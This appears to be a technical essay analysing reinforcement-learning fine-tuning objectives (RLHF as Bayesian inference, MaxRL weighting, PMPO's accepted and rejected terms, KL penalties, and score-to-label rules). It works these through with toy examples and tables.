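| Answer | π_ref | Labels, one or more rounds | Scores, one round | Scores, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
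| A | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.013 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.142 | 0.063 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With f = r, one round gives the policy π\* that maximises the RLHF objective at τ = η. The two-round column assumes that the first round's policy becomes the new reference. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(f/η) before normalisation, so k rounds give a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(kf/η), which is the target of a single round at temperature η/k. A third round would raise the probability of A to 0.974, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

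If developers instead keep the original reference in every E-step, the target never changes and A stays at 0.77 however long they train. Refreshing the reference therefore has the same effect on the target as lowering the temperature. Refreshing it ten times at η = 1 gives the same target policy as training once at η = 0.1, although the ten smaller steps are easier to estimate from samples.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior and exp(r/τ) as the evidence, so that maximising the RLHF objective means approximating the posterior π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the proof that the two are equivalent as mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference in general.

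Korbak and colleagues argue that the equivalence shows the penalty is more than a fix added to reward maximisation. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. They also cite methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results, and they conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution. That conclusion now looks too broad, since some recent recipes omit the penalty. The argument is stronger where variety matters, as in dialogue.

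The equivalence covers only the target distribution. To fit the policy to it, RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), while the M-step minimises KL(q̂ ‖ π). If the policy can represent the target exactly, both objectives lead to the same policy. If it can't, they lead to different approximations, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much this can matter when the reward is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest.

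RLHF with such a reward makes rejected answers less likely but still possible. In the toy case at τ = 1, it raises the accepted share only from 0.6 to 0.80, and it approaches the filtered policy (A at 2/3, C at 1/3) only as τ goes to zero. It can't use the filtered policy directly as its target, because KL(π ‖ q̂) is infinite for any policy that gives a rejected answer nonzero probability.

Lowering τ also has a drawback. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with three valid answers, whose filtered probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The first policy keeps those proportions and is valid 93% of the time. The second is valid 98% of the time but puts probability 0.88 on a single answer. At small τ, the RLHF objective ranks the second policy higher. Maximum likelihood on accepted answers ranks the first much higher, because its KL(q̂ ‖ π) is 0.07, compared with 0.91 for the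 second.

Dymetman proposes that this explains a commonly observed effect of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which improves a model's accuracy on one attempt but lowers its chance of solving a problem in many attempts, sometimes below what it was before this training. The mechanism is convincing in small examples, but it is still unclear how much of the loss of variety in large models it explains, particularly because many large-model training runs use no penalty.

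### Whether a score can be a likelihood

exp(f/η) can exceed 1, so it can't be used directly as a probability. If the scores have a maximum f_max, dividing by exp(f_max/η) keeps the result at or below 1. In the toy case, the success likelihoods become 1 for A, 0.37 for C, 0.14 for B and 0.05 for D. The constant cancels in the E-step, so its value isn't needed.

If the scores have no upper bound, no constant can rescale exp(f/η) to at most 1, so it isn't a success probability for any event. The update can still make sense if the normaliser N is finite, but N can also be infinite. Suppose a robot's action y has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy and the critic's score is y². For η of 2 or less, N is infinite and the E-step has no solution. Dymetman rules this out by assuming a bounded reward. For text of limited length, there are finitely many answers, so the scores have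 a maximum and the difficulty is mainly one of interpretation.

Because nobody knows the constant, though, a policy's "success rate" has no meaning as a number, and an increase in it is weak evidence of how often users will be satisfied. Maximising it also differs from maximising the average score, because exponentiation favours policies that gamble on a high score. At η = 1, a policy that always answers C has an average score of 1 and a success rate of 0.37, while a policy that flips a coin between A and D has an average score of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.52.

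The choice of η is harder to defend than the exponential. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving η, and the scale of a critic's scores is often arbitrary. The scale of Bradley–Terry reward scores is meaningful, since e^(f_A − f_B) is the odds that A beats B. At η = 1, the update multiplies A's odds against B by those odds, or about 7.4 when the scores differ by 2. Setting η = 1 therefore treats the scores as one comparison's worth of evidence, but this doesn't explain why that should be the right amount. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings.

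MPO avoids choosing η directly. The developer sets a limit ε on the average KL(q ‖ π_old), and the algorithm finds the temperature that uses up the limit by minimising

$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\varepsilon + \eta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{f(y,x)/\eta}\big]$$

with the second term averaged over states. In the toy case, ε = 0.33 gives η ≈ 1. If the critic doubles all its scores, η becomes 2 and the new policy is the same as before. The MPO experiments support this choice, since the same limits worked across very different tasks while a hand-set regulariser needed retuning.

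Still, MPO is an odd kind of Bayesian inference, because the developer decides how far the posterior may move and then solves for a likelihood that moves it that far. Normally the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arises, and together with the evidence it determines how far the posterior moves. Binary labels fix the likelihood, so the developer doesn't have to solve for one.

### Why rare successes count for more

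The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. When training on many prompts, maximizing the log of the success rate p therefore weights each prompt by 1/p relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes p itself. With 100 samples per prompt, a prompt with a 6% success rate yields about six accepted answers, each with a weight of 1/6, and a prompt with a 60% success rate yields about sixty, each with a weight of 1/60, so a success on the harder prompt counts ten times as much.

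Pooling all accepted answers and weighting them equally undoes this, because the easy prompt then contributes ten times as many examples and the first gradient step is that of the plain success rate. Maximizing the logarithm of the success rate requires averaging within each prompt first, then across prompts.

Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms differ mainly in this weighting. Sampling a fixed number of answers and averaging over the correct ones is approximately gradient ascent on log p, and sampling until a set number of correct answers appears makes it exact. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, is close to ascent on the arcsine of √p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give the general weights, which work out as follows:

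| Success rate | Plain success rate | GRPO, idealised | MaxRL, 16 terms | Log success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO's weights rise again on very easy prompts, so a prompt the model solves 95% of the time gets slightly more weight than one it solves 6% of the time.

MaxRL is the method that Tajwar and colleagues propose for maximising the log success rate with a limited number of samples. It rests on the expansion

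$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term. If we sample N answers and divide the summed gradients of the correct ones by the number correct instead of by N, the result is an unbiased estimate for the first N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective itself closer to the logarithm, as well as reducing noise. They also cap the weight on hard prompts at N, since a prompt with no correct answer in the sample contributes nothing.

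The experiments support using the logarithm of the success rate. On image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible, MaxRL came close to it given enough samples, while plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress when it started from low accuracy. On a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO optimizes the plain success rate. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples at test time. In seven of eight comparisons, it improved the chance of at least one success in many attempts relative to both the untrained model and GRPO.

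On a small model trained for 50 passes over a school mathematics dataset, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm of the success rate p to p itself. If the policy is flexible enough to solve every prompt, any increasing function of p has the same optimum. They add that log p is a true likelihood only when there is a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues treat the reasoning text as a hidden variable and the final result as the answer, which satisfies that condition for most mathematics problems. Essays and advice have many acceptable answers, so for them the case for the logarithm has to rest on empirical results.

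The MaxRL results come from reliable checkers, and the weighting is riskier with unreliable ones. Suppose the model can't solve a prompt, but the checker wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred. Maximizing the logarithm of the success rate gives these wrong answers the same total weight as the accepted answers on a prompt the model solves 60% of the time. Maximizing the success rate itself would give the wrong answers a sixtieth of the weight of those on the other prompt.

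### What the inference leaves out

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the "posterior" in these methods, unlike a posterior in the usual sense, doesn't express what the learner believes, given the data, about which action is best. Their example has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives the same reward, either +2 or −2, but the learner doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over more than a few rounds, the sensible plan is to try action 2 once, then stay with it if the reward is 2 and otherwise switch to action 1. If the reward is −2, the learner loses a total of 3 compared with always choosing action 1.

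An update by exponentiated expected reward does nearly the opposite. If both values are equally likely, action 2 has an expected reward of 0, less than every alternative. With 1,000 actions, a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the update gives action 2 a probability of about 0.04%, although it has a 50% chance of being the best action. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best, would try it half the time.

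The exponential update uses only the expected score, so it doesn't distinguish an action known to be mediocre from one nobody has tried. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that such methods do well where exploration isn't the limiting factor. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of judged answers is such a case, because there is nothing left to explore. This is a problem when the policy also determines which answers get judged next. If a reward model's estimate for an unusual proof is uncertain, the proof will tend to get a middling score, and the update then makes it less likely to reach a judge who could resolve the uncertainty.

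## How rejected examples enter the update

Accepted-only EM gives rejected answers a weight of zero, so on a prompt with a 6% success rate, about 94 of every 100 sampled answers contribute nothing to the update. Rejected answers still lose probability when accepted ones gain it, since probabilities must sum to one, but good answers missing from the sample lose probability too. If a batch contains an accepted answer A and a rejected answer B, training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B and the unsampled answers C and D, even though the judge would have accepted C.

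### Describing successes by what remains

Abdolmaleki and colleagues bring the failures in through the identity p(S|y,x) = 1 − p(S′|y,x), where S′ is the event that the answer fails. The E-step then becomes

$$\hat q(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\big(1-p(S'|y,x)\big)}{1-Z'}$$

Let t be the distribution of rejected answers, which is π_ref·p(S′|y,x) divided by the rejected share Z′. In the toy case, t gives B a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25. The reference policy is a mixture of its successes and its failures, π_ref = Z·q̂ + Z′·t, so anyone who knows the whole and the failures can work out the successes by subtraction:

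$$\hat q = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - Z'\,t}{Z}$$

Putting this into the M-step's average of log π over q̂ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[\log\pi] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi] - \frac{Z'}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi]$$

The average of log π over the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. Taking out the common factor Z′/Z leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[\log\pi] = \frac{Z'}{Z}\Big(-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi] - \frac{1}{Z'}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\Big) + \text{constant}$$

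The expression in brackets lowers the probability of rejected answers and penalises distance from the reference policy with a weight of 1/Z′, which is 2.5 in the toy case. The derivation fixes both the direction and the weight of this KL penalty, whereas in RLHF the penalty is a design choice.

At that weight, the reject-only objective is the accepted-only objective in another form, so for a single prompt both have the same optimal policy. Developers need samples of accepted answers to estimate the accepted-only objective, but they can estimate the reject-only objective from samples of rejected answers and the reference policy, without any accepted answers.

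Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace 1/Z′ with a single constant β, which gives the reject-only objective they use:

$$\mathcal{J}_r = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

### The optimal policy for a given β

Suppose the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Apart from a constant, the reject-only objective is a weighted sum of log-probabilities in which answer y has weight β·π_ref(y|x) − t(y|x). The weights add up to β − 1. If β exceeds 1 and no weight is negative, the maximum is the policy proportional to them:

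$$\pi^* = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - t}{\beta - 1}$$

| Answer | π_ref | t | π\* at β = 5 | π\* at β = 2.5 | Weights at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.05 |

At β = 2.5, the policy is the filtered distribution from the E-step. At β = 5, the penalty is too strong for one round to remove the failures, and B and D together keep a quarter of the probability. At β = 2, the objective has no maximum because B's weight is negative, so it rises without limit as B's probability goes to zero.

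With binary labels, a rejected answer has weight π_ref·(β − 1/Z′), so a maximum exists only if β is at least 1/Z′. This threshold rises as training succeeds. If developers refresh the reference after the round at β = 5, the rejected share is 0.25 and the threshold is 4. After another round at β = 5, the share is 0.0625 and the threshold is 16, so the same β is now too small. Any constant β will eventually fall below the threshold on prompts where the policy rarely gives rejected answers, unless the labels are relative and always mark a fixed fraction of answers as failures.

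At the other extreme, if every answer the reference policy can give is a failure, t equals π_ref, and for any β above 1 the best policy is π_ref itself. With exact expectations, a prompt that the model can never solve therefore teaches it nothing about that prompt. The method does help on prompts that the model solves rarely. If the accepted share is 5%, GRPO gets no signal from most groups of eight, but lowering one of the failed answers frees some probability, and about 5% of this goes to correct answers that nobody has yet seen. The other 95% goes to different failures, so the signal is real but weak. (These figures assume that the freed probability spreads in proportion to the current policy. A network may do better or worse, depending on what the failures have in common.)

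### The combined objective

PMPO adds the two objectives, with a weight of α on accepted answers and 1 − α on rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{J}_{ar} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[\log\pi] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives accepted-only EM, and setting α = 0 gives reject-only training. In practice, PMPO computes the averages over q̂ and t from the accepted and rejected samples, respectively. Because it averages each group separately, α sets their relative influence regardless of group size. With 10 accepted answers, 1,000 rejected ones and α = 0.5, each accepted answer counts as much as 100 rejected ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 when both kinds of feedback are equally reliable, and otherwise shifting weight towards the more reliable kind.

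The same argument as before gives the best unrestricted policy:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\alpha\,\hat q - (1-\alpha)\,t + \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\beta + 2\alpha - 1}$$

A rejected answer now has weight π_ref·(β − (1 − α)/Z′), so with binary labels the objective has a maximum only if

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{Z'}$$

This bound follows directly from the paper's objective but is not a result from the paper. At equality, the best policy is q̂ for every α, so with the exact weight and unlimited data, α does not affect where training ends. In practice, α matters because real data are limited and noisy and β is rarely exact.

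Abdolmaleki and colleagues give β > 1 − α as the condition for stable learning in their language experiments, and their conference poster likewise suggests β ≥ 1 for reject-only training. The paper's condition matches the exact bound only when the reference policy always fails. In the toy case with α = 0.5, the threshold for β is 0.5 under the paper's condition and 1.25 under the exact bound.

### What happened when β varied

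Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in control experiments with simulated bodies and manipulators. They also varied β when fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. In both settings, the model produced four outputs per round, and the training procedure marked the better two as accepted and the worse two as rejected. Half of all outputs therefore counted as failures, so the exact bound is 2(1 − α).

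| Training | Observed in control | Observed on Gemma 2B | 1 − α | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only, α = 1 | insensitive to β | stable whatever the β | 0 | 0 |
| Both, α = 0.5 | learns over a wide range, best on all tasks above 0.5 | learns | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rejected only, α = 0 | needs β above 1 | needs β above 1 | 1 | 2 |

In control tasks, training only on rejected examples could quickly collapse without the KL penalty. This strongly supports the claim that learning from failures needs the penalty, and the results from training only on accepted examples support the claim that learning from successes doesn't.

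When the reference policy follows the trained one, a larger β mostly slows learning down, which may be why accepted-only training still worked at β = 2. In the toy case, one round at β = 2 would leave 27% of the probability on rejected answers, compared with none at β = 0, but each further round multiplies that share by two thirds.

The sweeps are less informative about the exact threshold. Reject-only training worked at β values between 1 and 2, where an unrestricted policy has no optimum if some answers are always rejected. The rejected share was always one half, so the results can't show whether the necessary β varies with 1/Z′. Testing that would require labels that don't depend on rank and prompts with very different failure rates.

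### Why training can work below the bound

Gradient ascent can converge to a definite policy even when the objective has no maximum. As the probability of B goes to zero, log π(B) keeps falling, but the probabilities of the other answers converge. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* for a closely related method, which raises the average of (r − V)·log π over answers from a fixed policy. Here r is the reward and V is a baseline, a constant that the developer subtracts from every reward.

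PMPO's objective has this form if the baseline V is −β and the reward of an answer is α·p(S|y,x)/Z − (1 − α)·p(S′|y,x)/Z′. The average of these rewards under the reference policy is 2α − 1. Arnal and colleagues prove that a policy with one adjustable score per answer, trained with exact gradients, changes its behaviour abruptly when the baseline reaches the average reward. For PMPO, this happens at β = 1 − 2α, which is 1 when training uses only rejected examples (α = 0) and 0 when α = 0.5.

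Above that value, training converges to a policy that doesn't depend on where it started. To find it, subtract a constant from all the weights, set any negative results to zero and rescale. The constant must be the one that makes the remaining weights add up to their original total. At β = 2 in the reject-only toy case, the total is 1 and the constant is 0.1, so A ends at 0.7 and C at 0.3. Lower values give:

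| β | A | C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So a β slightly below the bound reduces variety. The policy still stops producing the rejected answers, but it also starts to lose the rarer accepted ones. At β = 1.25, C disappears although the judge never rejected it. Below β = 1, the result depends on the starting policy, and the method can even fail. At β = 0.5, for example, a policy that starts close enough to always answering D will end up always answering D.

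Combined training at α = 0.5 has a weaker requirement, since any β above zero is enough for convergence to a unique policy. A small β still narrows the policy. In the toy case, A ends at 0.77 with β = 0.5 and at 0.93 with β = 0.25. The theorem's thresholds fit the sweeps better than the exact bound does for both kinds of training. Reject-only training failed without a β above 1, while combined training learned over a wider range.

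Labeling outputs by rank also explains part of the gap. An output of middling quality is sometimes among the better two of four and sometimes among the worse two, so its failure likelihood is about 0.5. Its weight in reject-only training is then positive for any β above 1. At β = 1.5, only outputs with a failure likelihood above 0.75, roughly the worst third, have negative weights.

Restricting the policy can lower the bound further. Suppose the reference policy is a standard normal distribution over a single number, larger numbers are always better, and the trained policy must also be normal. Reject-only training with labels from groups of four then has an optimum for every β above about 1.66, because a normal distribution can't remove bad actions individually. This bound is still above 1.5, so the restriction alone doesn't explain why training succeeds at that value.

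Whether these explanations carry over to neural networks is conjecture. Several other features of the experiments could have kept training stable. Because the reference policy keeps moving, training never fully optimises any single objective. The language model made one pass over its prompts, so training had little opportunity to push the probability of any particular rejected text towards zero. Shared parameters could help or hurt, as they did with likelihood displacement in DPO. The published sweeps are not enough to separate these effects.

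Arnal and colleagues extend their result to repeated rounds. As long as the baseline V stays below the average reward, a round never lowers the expected reward, but a baseline that is too high can eliminate good answers early, and a very low one slows progress. They conclude that training on another policy's answers should give more weight to successes than to failures, and they report supporting experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering V corresponds to raising β, so this conclusion favors erring on the high side when choosing β.

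Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, which means avoiding behaviour for which there is little evidence in the data. This pessimism lets them guarantee that the learner does about as well as any policy that the data cover well, without requiring data on every policy the learner might try. The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to PMPO, because their objective also contains a KL penalty in the opposite direction. The interpretation still applies to PMPO, because adding β times the average of log π over reference samples pulls the policy back towards answers in the data.

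According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), guaranteeing stability in general requires a baseline as low as the smallest negative reward, but such a baseline risks sacrificing performance. With this baseline, no answer has a negative weight, which corresponds to the exact bound in PMPO. PMPO has the same tradeoff. A β at or above 1/Z′ gives a well-defined optimum that is no better than filtering, while a smaller β pushes harder against failures at some risk to the good answers.

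### Loose steps in the derivation

Replacing 1/Z′ with a constant is the largest approximation. The weight should be 1.11 for a prompt on which 90% of answers fail and 10 for one on which 10% fail. At β = 2.5, the unrestricted policy would still fail 83% of the time on the harder prompt after one round, while the objective on the easier prompt has no maximum. Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that more failures should mean a weaker penalty, but they use the constant for simplicity. Developers who sample many answers per prompt could estimate Z′ and set each prompt's weight accordingly, but four answers would give a poor estimate.

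The normaliser also changed between the paper's first version, of October 2024, and its third, of March 2025. The third version divides by Z′ instead of the Z in the exact lower bound, which drops the factor Z′/Z. Dropping it is harmless for a single prompt, where it only scales the objective, but changes the relative weights of different prompts. Without the factor, reject-only training that averages within each prompt takes its first step along the gradient of −log(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, this gives a prompt with a 6% success rate a weight of 1.06 and one with a 95% success rate a weight of 20. Maximising log p instead favours hard prompts. If the labels always reject half the answers, Z′/Z is 1 and dropping it has no effect.

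The paper's appendix places β inside the bracket that 1 − α multiplies, with a sign, evidently a mistake, that would reward distance from the reference policy. With the sign corrected, the penalty on that distance has weight (1 − α)β and vanishes when α = 1, as the derivation implies it should. In the main objective, Abdolmaleki and colleagues made α and β independent for cleaner comparisons. A value of β copied from one formula into the other at α = 0.5 would therefore be off by a factor of two.

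A separate problem arises when the likelihoods come from a critic's score f. The paper allows p(S|y,x) to be proportional to exp(f/η) and p(S′|y,x) to exp(−f/η′), with separate temperatures. The complement identity requires the two likelihoods to sum to one for every answer, but these exponentials can't if the answers have more than two different scores. The objectives for successes and failures then have different targets. With the toy rewards and both temperatures at 1, the success likelihood leads to a policy that gives A probability 0.77 and B probability 0.08. Reject-only training, at the smallest β that gives a maximum, leads to probabilities of 0.51 for A and 0.26 for B.

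The appendix offers a consistent alternative, in which the success likelihood is e^f/(e^f + e^−f) and the failure likelihood is one minus that. But this success likelihood levels off for high scores, so the E-step no longer matches the RLHF optimum. With this alternative, A gets only 0.54. The gap doesn't affect the main experiments, because those turned the scores into binary labels before training.

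### Direction and estimation of the KL term

The derivation puts π_ref first in the KL divergence because the averages are over answers from the reference policy. This order also allows the objective to have a maximum. As the probability of a rejected answer goes to zero, the reject term grows like −log π. KL(π_ref ‖ π) contains the same logarithm but is subtracted from the objective, so a large enough β can cancel this growth. KL(π ‖ π_ref) would stay finite, so with a fixed set of rejected answers the objective would have no maximum for any β.

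In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) nevertheless reverse the penalty, putting π first, to keep the policy within the range of reasonable behaviour. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns to play Minecraft inside a learned simulation of the game, using PMPO with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. They report that the balance between the three terms is highly robust. This is probably because their training actions come from the current policy. Once a bad action becomes rare, it seldom appears in the sample, so the update pushes its probability down less even without the penalty, whereas training on a fixed dataset of rejected answers would keep pushing their probability down.

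It helps to check the direction of the KL divergence in the code as well as in the paper. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) found that an earlier control method's public code minimised the opposite direction from the one reported in its paper, which notably affected performance.

For a language model, nobody can sum the KL divergence over all possible answers. Abdolmaleki and colleagues split it by token instead. They take an answer ỹ of L tokens sampled from the reference policy, and at each position they compare the two models' full distributions over the next token:

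$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,\tilde y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,\tilde y_{<i})\big)$$

Here ỹ_{<i} means the tokens before position i. Each divergence on the right is a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy to calculate exactly from both models' outputs. The first token's term involves no sampling. Later terms depend on the preceding tokens, and the sampled answer gives an unbiased estimate of their average.

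Reject-only training depends heavily on computing the KL term over the whole vocabulary. Suppose each toy answer is a single token, β is 2.5 and the batch contains one rejected B. With the exact KL term, the weights on the log-probabilities are 1 for A, −0.25 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D, so training lowers the probability of B and supports the alternatives. An estimate that used only the sampled token's log-probability would take less compute, but its KL term would add 2.5 to B's weight and the reject term would subtract only 1. B's weight would be 1.5, so training on a rejected answer would make it more likely.

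For the same reason, the sampled answers in the estimate have to represent the reference policy as a whole. If they were all failures, the penalty would protect alternatives only at points that failed answers reach, and the later steps of a correct solution could drift. Access to the reference model's outputs doesn't remove this requirement, because the estimate still requires sampling the text before each token.

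Abdolmaleki and colleagues write in their appendix that learning from negative feedback is feasible only with a correct KL term and access to the reference policy. In one robotics experiment, they had recorded behaviour but no output probabilities from the policy that produced it, so they estimated the KL term by imitating all 140,000 recorded episodes. Only the first 40,000 supplied accept and reject labels. In a case like this, training on rejected examples alone therefore requires many unlabelled examples.

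## Turning a critic's scores into accept and reject labels

In the experiments of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, no person accepts or rejects the policy's outputs. A critic scores them, and a rule turns the scores into labels:

1. Sample one or more outputs y for the input x from the reference policy.
2. Score each output with the critic, which gives f(y,x).
3. Choose a baseline b(x) for that input, such as the average or median score.
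4. Accept y if f(y,x) ≥ b(x), and reject it otherwise.

"Success" therefore means scoring at least as well as the baseline, and the choice of baseline decides what the policy learns to imitate.

### Average, median and rank

In the toy case, the average score under the reference policy is 0.9, so the rule accepts A (2) and C (1) and rejects B (0) and D (−1). If C's score falls from 1 to 0.85, the average falls to 0.87 and the rule rejects C. This small change means that training lowers C's probability instead of raising it. Training on accepted answers alone would now lead to a policy that always answers A, whereas with the original scores it would give C a third of the probability.

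The median is less sensitive to small score changes here. A makes up 40% of the reference policy's answers and scores above C, while B and D together make up another 40% and score below it. The median is therefore C's score, and C stays accepted when that score drops to 0.85. With any threshold, though, a tiny change can flip the label of an answer that scores close to it, and a developer can't tell in advance which answers those will be.

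Most of the experiments instead accept the better two of four outputs, so an output's label depends on the other three. C loses to two A's but beats two B's, so the same answer can get either label. If we draw four independent answers from the toy reference policy and break ties at random, the chances work out as follows:

| Answer | Score | Average baseline | Chance of being in the top two of four |
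|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | accepted | 0.87 |
| B | 0 | rejected | 0.17 |
| C | 1 | accepted | 0.50 |
| D | −1 | rejected | 0.01 |

Over many groups, ranking turns yes-or-no labels into a graded success likelihood. One exact round on the accepted answers would give probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.20 for C, 0.10 for B and 0.002 for D, close to those from exponentiated scores at η = 1 (0.77, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.01). The grading depends only on the order of the scores, so the fall in C's score to 0.85 doesn't change the result, and neither would a fall to 0.01.

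### A baseline that rises with the policy

With fixed labels, a second round of accepted-only training did not change the toy policy, which stayed at two thirds A and one third C. If the baseline is instead the average score, which is 1.67 after the first round, the rule rejects C and the second round leaves only A. Training with a relative baseline can therefore narrow the policy to the best answer, but it also removes acceptable answers such as C, which fixed labels would keep.

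The EM guarantee applies to each round separately, because it concerns the probability of one fixed event, and that event changes whenever the baseline does. Even when the baseline changes, an exact round that uses only accepted outputs can't lower the critic's average score on a prompt, because the outputs that reach any given threshold score at least as high on average as all outputs together.

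Under the top-two rule, the acceptance rate doesn't measure progress because it stays at 50% throughout training, however much the policy improves. Developers have to track the raw scores or, better, results on an independent test.

### Groups of only good or only bad answers

About 13% of four-answer groups from the toy reference policy contain only A's and C's, so the top-two rule rejects two acceptable answers. About 2.6% contain only B's and D's, so the rule accepts two failures, which is the defect that *CoRPO* found in GRPO.

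Whether using a relative label is a mistake depends on what the score means. For a walking robot, "better than its usual step" is a sensible target at every stage of training, because there is no correct step. A proof or a refusal of a dangerous request has to meet an absolute standard, which a relative label can contradict.

The threshold rule can accept failed attempts when an automatic checker supplies the scores. Suppose a model fails a mathematics problem eight times and the checker gives every attempt a zero. If the baseline is the group's average, it is also zero, so every attempt meets it and the rule as written accepts all eight. A fixed baseline of 0.5 rejects them all, as it should, because the reject term is meant to handle cases where every attempt fails.

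### What the size of a score is worth

A label records whether a score is above or below the baseline, but not by how much. A single round of threshold labels therefore can't teach the policy that A is better than C or that D is worse than B.

When a checker gives only zeros and ones, PMPO recovers the relative weights that are lost when scores become labels. If a prompt has a success rate of 10%, a success is 0.9 above the average and a failure is 0.1 below it, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives a success nine times the weight of a failure. PMPO ignores the sizes of these differences, but it averages successes and failures separately. With 10 successes, 90 failures and α = 0.5, each success has a weight of 0.05 and each failure about 0.0056, which is the same nine-to-one ratio.

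The loss is more serious when the critic scores a single random outcome. Suppose one action gains 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 20, for an average of −1.1. Another gains or loses 2 points with equal odds, for an average of 0. A baseline equal to the policy's average return lies between −1.1 and 0, so the rule accepts the first action 90% of the time and the second only 50% of the time. Training on these labels favours the worse action. The fault disappears if the critic estimates each action's average return and the rule compares that estimate with the baseline.

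In exchange, the developer no longer has to worry about the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves every label unchanged, so nobody needs a temperature η, and a task with large rewards doesn't drown out one with small rewards. Labels can also limit the damage from a bad score. Abdolmaleki and colleagues cite earlier work on learning from recorded behaviour, where binary weights often worked better than graded ones. Suppose the critic wrongly gives B a score of 5 instead of 0. After one exact round on accepted answers, or one round with exponentiated scores, B ends up with this much probability:

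| Rule | Correct score for B | B overrated by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated scores, η = 1 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Fixed baseline of 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Median baseline | 0 | 0.43 |
| Top two of four | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The average baseline does worst because the wrong score raises the average to 2.4, above even A's score, so B becomes the only accepted answer. Binary labels protect against outliers only if the baseline is also robust to them.

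In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that reward noise averaging to zero leaves the gradient of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, correct on average. The noise only adds variance, which more samples reduce. Developers can therefore choose between many noisy scores that are easy to obtain and fewer accurate ones. A systematic error in the reward, however, shifts the gradient, and averaging over more samples does not remove the shift.

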